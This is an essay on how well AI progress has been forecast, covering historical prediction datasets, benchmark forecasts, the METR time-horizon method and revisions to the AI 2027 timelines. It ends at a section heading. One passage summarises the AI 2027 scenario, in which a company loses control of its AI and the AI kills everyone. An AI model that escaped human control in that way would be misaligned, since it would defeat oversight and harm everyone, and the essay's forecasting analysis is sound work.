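The roboticist Hans Moravec explained why people misjudge which step comes next. He wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. Seeing and moving evolved over a billion years, so people do both without noticing the effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. People who judge how advanced a machine is by how hard its task feels to them will therefore be too impressed by chess.

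Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, combined these ideas with two others in her list of four fallacies:

- *Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.* This is Dreyfus's first-step fallacy.
- *Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.* This is the assumption that Moravec's paradox contradicts.
- *The lure of wishful mnemonics.* Researchers name a program or test after the human ability they hope it has. Drew McDermott, who coined the phrase in 1976, advised a programmer who had called a routine "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed that it understood.
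- *Intelligence is all in the brain.* Many researchers assume that a mind can do without a body, while Mitchell cites evidence that human thought depends on perception, movement and emotion.

General-purpose models have weakened the first of these objections. Deep Blue could only play chess, but a single language model can write software, summarise a contract and explain a proof, so an improvement in its successor is evidence of progress in more than one skill. People still commit the fallacy when they treat a result in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, as evidence of similar progress in managing a company.

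Moravec's paradox, that things easy for people are hard for machines, no longer holds for conversation but has held up better for physical skills. Mitchell's examples of the paradox included carrying on a conversation, and within two years of her paper millions of people were talking to ChatGPT. She also considered charades far beyond any AI of the time, partly because it takes linguistic skill and a sense of what other people are thinking.

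Wishful mnemonics are as common as ever. Companies sell "reasoning" models that "think", and benchmarks are still named after the broad abilities they sample. Mitchell points out that machines had beaten people on tests named for reading comprehension and language understanding by exploiting statistical shortcuts. McDermott's remedy also works against dismissive labels, since "autocomplete" is no better a guide than "reasoning" to whether a model's code will run.

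Mitchell's argument that intelligence may depend on having a body has fared worst as a reason to expect slow progress in office work. She may well be right about human intelligence, but a machine doesn't have to work the same way, and models without bodies now do a good deal of what she thought might depend on having one. She also expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue, and more than five years later no winter has come. Her examples of optimism included a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Most people would still call that too early, but it looks much less foolish than it did in 2021.

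### Counting the predictions

Famous examples can't show what forecasters usually say. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong turned each of these dates into a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the 50% year if they gave one. He did not adjust the date when someone predicted slightly weaker or stronger AI. This coding is rough, since "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can come out 50 years apart.

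The study is the usual source for the joke that AI is always 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions it attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The predictions do cluster in that range, but about two-thirds fell outside it.

The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained judgement, so Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction.

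AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, survey results and some entries that researchers had collected in a biased way, leaving 65 predictions. It then re-sorted the forecasters by what they worked on. The first two columns of figures below are from Armstrong's recount, which Grace published, and the last is from AI Impacts.

| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
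|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

People working on AGI expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did, which would make sense if beliefs about AGI influence who joins the field. Some of these groups contain only six recent forecasters. Forecasts in public statements were also roughly ten years earlier than those in surveys of similar people, probably because people with exciting forecasts are more eager to announce them.

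Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and inferred that recent forecasts probably shared their faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. If equal numbers of people had said in 1990 that AI was 10, 20 and 30 years away, the first two groups would have failed by 2012, but the third couldn't have failed yet. The failed predictions would average 15 years and the whole set 20, however good or bad the forecasters were. AI Impacts also compared old and new predictions directly, and found similar spreads before and after 2000. The six from before 1980 were more optimistic, all expecting AI in less than 30 years.

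The data count against the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive just in time to save them from death. Among 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, Armstrong and Sotala found only 12 (22%) within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In the edited data, the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was practically zero (−0.017). AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law may still hold for mind uploading, which would save a life more directly, but nobody kept the data behind the original claim.

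None of this measures accuracy very well, because most of the dates haven't arrived. The forecasts are also less independent than they look, since Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 to the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews.

### Driverless cars: the capability came late

Several predictions that self-driving cars would arrive by 2020 were wrong. In 2016, *Business Insider* expected 10 million of them on the road by then, and several carmakers also gave 2020 as their date. Mitchell quotes Elon Musk's promise in 2019: "A year from now, we'll have over a million cars with full self-driving".

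Progress on ordinary roads misled them. A car that needs help once every 1,000 miles makes an impressive demonstration, but American drivers cover roughly half a million miles for every crash the police record. After the demonstration looks finished, the car must therefore still become several hundred times more reliable before it can do without a driver. Most of that work concerns rare events, such as a fallen power line or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

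Driverless cars did arrive, in a limited form. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 and has since expanded to other American cities. Its fleet still numbered in the low thousands at the end of 2025, so Musk was wrong about the date and even more wrong about the scale.

Sceptics have also made wrong predictions. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has scored every New Year since. He was right that driverless cars would spread far more slowly than the carmakers said. But he didn't expect a driverless taxi service to pick up and drop off passengers anywhere they chose in even part of a major American city before 2032. Waymo seems to have done that about eight years sooner. Brooks stresses that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck, so whether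 he was wrong depends partly on what "driverless" means.

### Radiologists: the job stayed

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hinton made a forecast about software and drew a conclusion about employment from it. The forecast was partly right, because programs came to match specialists at finding particular abnormalities in particular kinds of scan, but none took over the full range of images a radiologist reads. The conclusion about employment was wrong because radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with the patient's history, discuss it with other doctors and take legal responsibility for the report. When software speeds up one part of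 that work, a hospital can order more scans instead of employing fewer people. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

Training a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school. A young doctor who gave up radiology in 2016 on Geoffrey Hinton's advice would otherwise have qualified when hospitals were struggling to fill radiology posts.

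## Have recent forecasts been too early or too late?

Most people who forecast AI's measured abilities after 2021 made the opposite mistake to Hinton's and expected slower progress than there was. They did better on jobs and economic growth, where most expected little change by now. Forecasts of when AGI itself would arrive have a bad record so far, but only the earliest predicted dates have passed.

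### Benchmarks

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting world events. As Williams recounts, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. That miss alone could be bad luck, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see about one in 43 such events happen, but forecasters later underestimated AI on other tests too.

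The Institute's LEAP panel now asks experts, superforecasters and the public such questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including those he made after joining the panel in August 2025. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
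|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd 32%, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. He gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between that trend and the older one, and the faster trend held. He also misread low scores. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores 2% looks hopeless but is only five doublings away from 64%.

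Some forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey that asked people to predict benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Respondents were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, but their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and nearly 13 too low on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks. Their FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's for the end of 2026. Underestimating AI was common in 2025, but some forecasts were accurate, and the size of the error depends on whose forecasts one counts.

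In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, withdrew a forecast she had made seven weeks earlier. In January she had guessed that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours. That estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra also looked at individual tasks. METR's suite contained 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She raised her guess for December to over 100 hours. METR's tasks can reliably measure horizons only up to 16 hours, so she may never be able to check the new forecast.

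### Mathematics

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. By early December 2026 AI had contributed to claimed solutions of two, though mathematicians are much more confident in one than in the other.

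The more certain one is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how irregularly prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of an argument. The maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified it the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several separate proof checkers had also accepted it, so an error is now very unlikely.

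Mathematicians still have to work out why the proof succeeds. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) predicts an "arduous" journey to human understanding and defends the institute's unhurried evaluation. The institute's president told the BBC that it had not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

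The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI published an unreleased model's proof, with a Lean version, that it can when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The Clay Institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims the two that amount to a disproof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Quanta Magazine ran the headline *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Three months later, mathematicians had still not verified the result as confidently as the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays the BBC.

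Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have since posted a different Navier–Stokes paper, which claims that a flow can break down with no outside force at all. They had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* appeared in late November. OpenAI also claims to have solved half of a third problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted that half in November, but that OpenAI had convened the committee itself and had not yet shared the model's 1,147-page written proof.

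A strict scorer could dispute whether AI has "solved" either of the first two problems. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis before Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me", so a person and a machine solved it together. OpenAI's system had less human help, with up to 10,000 agents working for about 88 hours, but mathematicians are less sure of its proof. Even so, a median of 2054 was too late. OpenAI's researchers were also too pessimistic. They had given the model all six unsolved Millennium problems, and Noam Brown, one of the researchers, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

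Even here, some forecasts were too early. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated claims with verdicts, marks this prediction as false.

### AI 2027 and its predecessor

Forecasters can also describe a whole sequence of events. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an imagined year-by-year account of 2022 to 2026. Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well. That deserves some credit, because Kokotajlo made his predictions before most people were paying attention. But a story contains many claims and few probabilities, so graders have a lot of freedom in judging it. People also remember this scenario partly because it did well, and nobody went back to grade the ones that did not.

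Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, clumsy AI agents appear in 2025 and become good enough at programming in 2026 to speed up research at a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company fully automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. In one ending, OpenBrain races against China and loses control of its AI, which kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control.

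In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. They calculated how fast each measured quantity had moved relative to the scenario and concluded that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65%, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 would become 51. The rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario spreads across 2027, would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, and by October Todd was citing 70–90% from the group's later work. At 75%, the same calculation puts this rise between August 2027 and the end of 2028.

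The authors' expected dates have moved both earlier and later. They had always thought 2027 was on the early side. Todd notes that the scenario followed their most likely course of events, not their median forecast. The table includes a new milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which an AI company reaches when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

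| When | Milestone | Forecast | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo: median 2028 | |
| November 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo: around 2030 | Later |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 | New milestone |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | Earlier |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: even chance before 2029 | Slightly earlier |
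| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: probably in 2027 | Earlier |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April move mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter timelines.

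The November move was a reaction to one report by four METR researchers. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, they estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario can therefore be too slow on this quantity, which its authors care about most, even though it is too fast on most of the quantities measured. The new date assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

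Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind that move. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important parts of the report on the grounds that they could help competitors. METR's range for the speed-up was also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so the bottom of METR's range equals the top of his.

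Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence himself, worries that some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

Other current forecasts are much later, partly because they are for harder milestones. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected weakly general AI in August 2028 and general AI in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported medians of 2050 for its experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Both sets of forecasts predate the METR report.

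### What company leaders said

Todd found that the heads of AI companies were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly. He says that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That rule is badly wrong for some leaders' claims, though it works for others.

| Who and when | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human probably by the end of 2025, or within two years | Wrong |
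| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and change what companies produce | Partly right |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Late |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that find new insights will probably arrive in 2026 | Right, in mathematics |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI will do most software engineering from start to finish in six to 12 months | Open until January 2027 |

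The agents Altman predicted succeeded in one profession, programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Shopping agents did worse. Walmart got disappointing results when it tried OpenAI's checkout tool (Observer, 2026).

It is harder to say how late Amodei's claim about code was. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer. But *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Depending on which figure one trusts, the prediction came true at Anthropic within ten months or had still not come true after 14. Amodei also had not limited the prediction to Anthropic, which has unusually good access to AI and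 strong reasons to use it.

Musk's claim was wrong by any reasonable test, and it would still be wrong if his deadline were slightly later. Leaders have an advantage over other forecasters in predicting what their own laboratories will do next. Altman's forecast of new insights came true partly because OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for one equation.

### Revenue, jobs and growth

Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue too, though less uniformly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was too high, and Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies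 by the end of December may be too.

People also used AI at work slightly more than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

Cautious forecasters have done best on jobs and growth. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. *AI 2027* predicted that disruption would begin around the end of 2026. Observer criticises this forecast for overlooking harm that had already started, citing unemployment of 5.7% among recent American graduates at the end of 2025, against 4.4% overall. Graduates may well be the first to suffer, but those two figures don't distinguish the effect of AI from that of an ordinary slowdown in hiring.

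In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The first year has passed without this happening, and the five-year period ends in 2030.

### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have been wrong in most of their predictions about what AI would be unable to do. In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Some of the faults he described, such as invented facts, persist, but progress did not stop as the title implied it would. The next four years brought the Olympiad medal and the Riemann proof. Marcus was wrong again in July 2025 when, as Todd recalls, he called Eric Schmidt's prediction of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy".

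Marcus has also been right. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and *2025 in AI predictions* scores that as correct. He is more accurate when he names a task and a date than when he makes a general claim about the technology.

In the spring of 2025 other sceptics pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that most people can solve. OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o had all scored 0.0%, and the newest reasoning models scored below 5%. By December 2025 GPT-5.2 had scored more than 50%.

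The flat scores were misleading. The test's designers had selected puzzles that existing models failed, so scores were guaranteed to be low at first. The test also gives no credit for nearly correct answers, so a model can improve for years while scoring zero, then score much higher once it reaches the level the puzzles require. The sceptics could still be right that such puzzles reveal a missing kind of intelligence, but the flat scores aren't evidence of slow progress.

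Many of the same sceptics also say there will be no AGI by 2030. Nobody can score that claim yet, and the sceptics' poor record of forecasting benchmark results doesn't refute it.

### Why an early benchmark doesn't confirm an early AGI

How much a surprising result should change someone's AGI forecast depends on how likely they thought that result was if AGI were still far away. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance. She thinks AI would have a 60% chance of solving a famous mathematics problem by 2026 if AGI were that close, and a 30% chance if it weren't, because proofs are easy to check and companies can train on them. If AI solves the problem, her estimate for AGI by 2030 should rise from 20% to 33%. If she had thought the solution only 5% likely without AGI nearby, her estimate should rise to 75%. Two people can reason correctly from the same proof and reach very different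 forecasts because they disagree about how much of general intelligence mathematics requires.

Measures of ordinary work can also give different results from benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam looks at the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete on real research inside the company. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, this length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied. By Naam's measure alone, the forecasters would seem to have been too early.

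### Who chooses the questions, and who scores them

Forecasting questions need clear answers, so they tend to be about tests that a computer can mark. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks all measure skill at mathematics or software, and the same advance can raise all three scores. Someone who underestimated that advance will get all three questions wrong because of one mistake.

The result also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% of the scenario's pace when they grouped similar predictions before combining them. When they counted every prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. To their credit, they prefer the lower figures, even though they were grading their own work. Todd, who was also grading himself, reports that two of his five formal forecasts missed because they were much too slow.

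His scorecard was biased toward catching forecasts that were too slow, because he published it in October and many of the forecasts were for the end of December. If someone predicts a score of 30% and a model reaches 50% in the spring, the forecast has already failed, but nobody can call a prediction of 90% too high until the year is over. This bias can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it does mean that Todd's revenue forecast could still prove too high.

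Forecasts of AGI have the opposite bias, because until AGI arrives, the only ones that can be proved wrong are those that were too early. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and he was wrong, as was Musk. A forecast of 2050 can be proved too late only if AGI arrives before then.

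## How does extrapolating a capability trend go wrong?

Todd's forecasts came out too low partly because he assumed a rate between an old trend and a newer, faster one. Anyone who extrapolates METR's time horizon has to make the same kind of choice. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the measure has flaws, but consider it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. The date a forecaster gets from it depends on which models she includes, what shape of curve she fits to them, and how long a task an AI must manage before she counts the milestone as reached. Reasonable forecasters can get dates that are years apart because they make these choices differently.

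### From a stopwatch to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method, which starts by timing people on a set of tasks. The 170 tasks included picking the shell script out of four file names (three seconds), fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies (eight hours). Skilled professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded at it. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable times.

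They then ran each model about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and a logistic curve describes the decline:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, while h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the 2025 data, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. With that slope, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 2.4 hours and 20% of tasks that take 60 hours. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do every 12-hour task or that it fails at all longer ones.

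The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240) between GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, with 110 minutes.

### Three windows, two sets of tasks

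In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* recalculated the trend with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table gives doubling times in days.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 |
| From 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 |
| From 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. On the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the left end of a line and raising the right end makes it steeper. (The line from 2019 hardly moved, but METR had not retested the oldest models and reused their old horizons.)

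This weakens a reassurance in the original paper. Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower every model's horizon together and leave the slope unchanged. But the new tasks moved the horizons of older and newer models in opposite directions.

The choice of starting year matters even more, since it changes the doubling time by a factor of 2.2. In 2025 the fast recent trend rested on only seven frontier models, and Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in it. They thought training models to act as agents might have produced a one-time jump, after which growth would slow. A forecaster who starts her trend line in 2024 because growth seems to speed up there is also choosing her evidence after looking at it. Starting in 2024 looks more justified now than it did in 2025, because later models kept to the faster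 pace.

### A month of work or a year of work

Suppose we want to know when AI will reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose this threshold partly because new employees often start to be useful after about a month, so an AI that could work for that long might pick up the background knowledge a job requires. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching a working month would take log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 7.4.

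| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 338 days (January 2027) | 657 days (November 2027) |
| 131 days | 498 days (June 2027) | 967 days (September 2028) |
| 196.5 days | 747 days (February 2028) | 1,450 days (January 2030) |

Using the slowest doubling time instead of the fastest makes the wait 2.2 times as long. Raising the threshold from month-long to year-long projects makes it 1.9 times as long, so the choice of threshold matters about as much as the choice of doubling time. A forecaster who thinks AGI requires an AI to manage decade-long projects would need 3.3 more doublings after the one-year threshold.

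Kwa and colleagues argue that forecasts are far more sensitive to the slope of the trend than to its level. They start from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, which was eight doublings short of a month. If METR had overstated that horizon by a factor of two, the month-long horizon would arrive 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would arrive 4.8 years later. This is correct, but people disagree about the horizon needed by much more than a factor of two. Of two forecasters behind *AI 2027*, one put the 80% horizon needed for a superhuman coder at 1.5 months and the other at ten years, an 80-fold difference. At the 4.5-month doubling time they were using, that difference shifts the forecast by 28 months.

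The starting point is also uncertain, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With an 89-day doubling time, a model would take 443 days to reach a working month from the lower end and 119 days from the upper end. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds about 2.3 doublings, or another 207 days.

### Why an S-curve looks like an exponential

Every calculation so far assumes that the horizon will go on doubling at a steady rate. Growth that starts this way often levels off, and the usual formula for that is also called logistic, though here it describes growth over time and not success on tasks:

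h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, m is the date when the horizon reaches half the ceiling, and k is the early growth rate. Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is so much larger than the 1 next to it that the formula is almost the same as the ordinary exponential L·e^(k(t − m)). The S-curve is below that exponential by a fraction equal to h/L, so at 1% of the ceiling it is 1% lower.

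The next table assumes a horizon of 12 hours today and an early doubling time of 89 days.

| Ceiling | Shortfall so far | Doubling time now | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 50% | 178 days | Never |
| 100 hours | 12% | 101 days | Never |
| 1,000 hours | 1.2% | 90 days | 360 days |
| None | 0% | 89 days | 338 days |

If the time horizon had a ceiling of 100 hours, AI would never manage a month of work, yet today's horizon would be only 12% below the exponential. METR's estimate is too imprecise to reveal a gap that small. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the horizon would pass a working month three weeks later than on the exponential, but would never reach a working year. Kwa and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off, and concluded that nobody could use their data to predict whether or when a plateau would come.

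Fitting an S-curve anyway doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to supply the ceiling. The *AI 2027* team assumed a ceiling of 2.0 in estimating when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, which is 1.5. They reported that changing the ceiling to anything between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, points out that all of these ceilings are above 1.5. A ceiling of 1.4 would have meant that AI never matched the best human. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out close to the scores AI had already reached.

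### When each doubling is quicker than the last

A forecaster can also draw a curve that bends upwards. Suppose the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes a fraction s less time than the one before. The doublings then take T, T(1 − s), T(1 − s)² and so on. These times add up to T/s, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

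The starting horizon doesn't appear in T/s. An AI that can manage one second of work and an AI that can manage a week of it both reach infinity in 40 months. The date depends only on T and s, and nobody knows s well. Here is how long an AI with a 12-hour horizon would take if its next doubling took four months:

| Speed-up per doubling (s) | One working month | One working year | Infinite horizon |
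|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 months | 30 months | Never |
| 5% | 14 months | 25 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 13 months | 22 months | 40 months |
| 20% | 11 months | 16 months | 20 months |

A few years of noisy data can't determine s because the first column of results barely changes, even though the last column changes completely.

There is a serious argument that an AI's horizon could be infinite. A task's length is how long it takes a person, so if an AI could do everything experts can do, however long it took them, there would be no limit to the length of the tasks it could do. Kwa and colleagues accept this reasoning and infer that if anyone ever builds such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

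Cotra gives a more concrete reason to expect the same thing. Debugging one failing test is hard to split among several people, but a year-long software project consists mostly of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might divide up and finish projects of almost any size, with some of them acting as managers. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

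titotal doubts that long tasks get easier in this way. An amateur can often do a week-long job by following tutorials, while a year-long job takes someone with years of experience, and models have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Both sides are arguing from intuition about human work here, and I don't think either argument settles the matter. Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, it could grow at a steady rate for another twenty years first. The argument gives no value for s.

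### The original AI 2027 model

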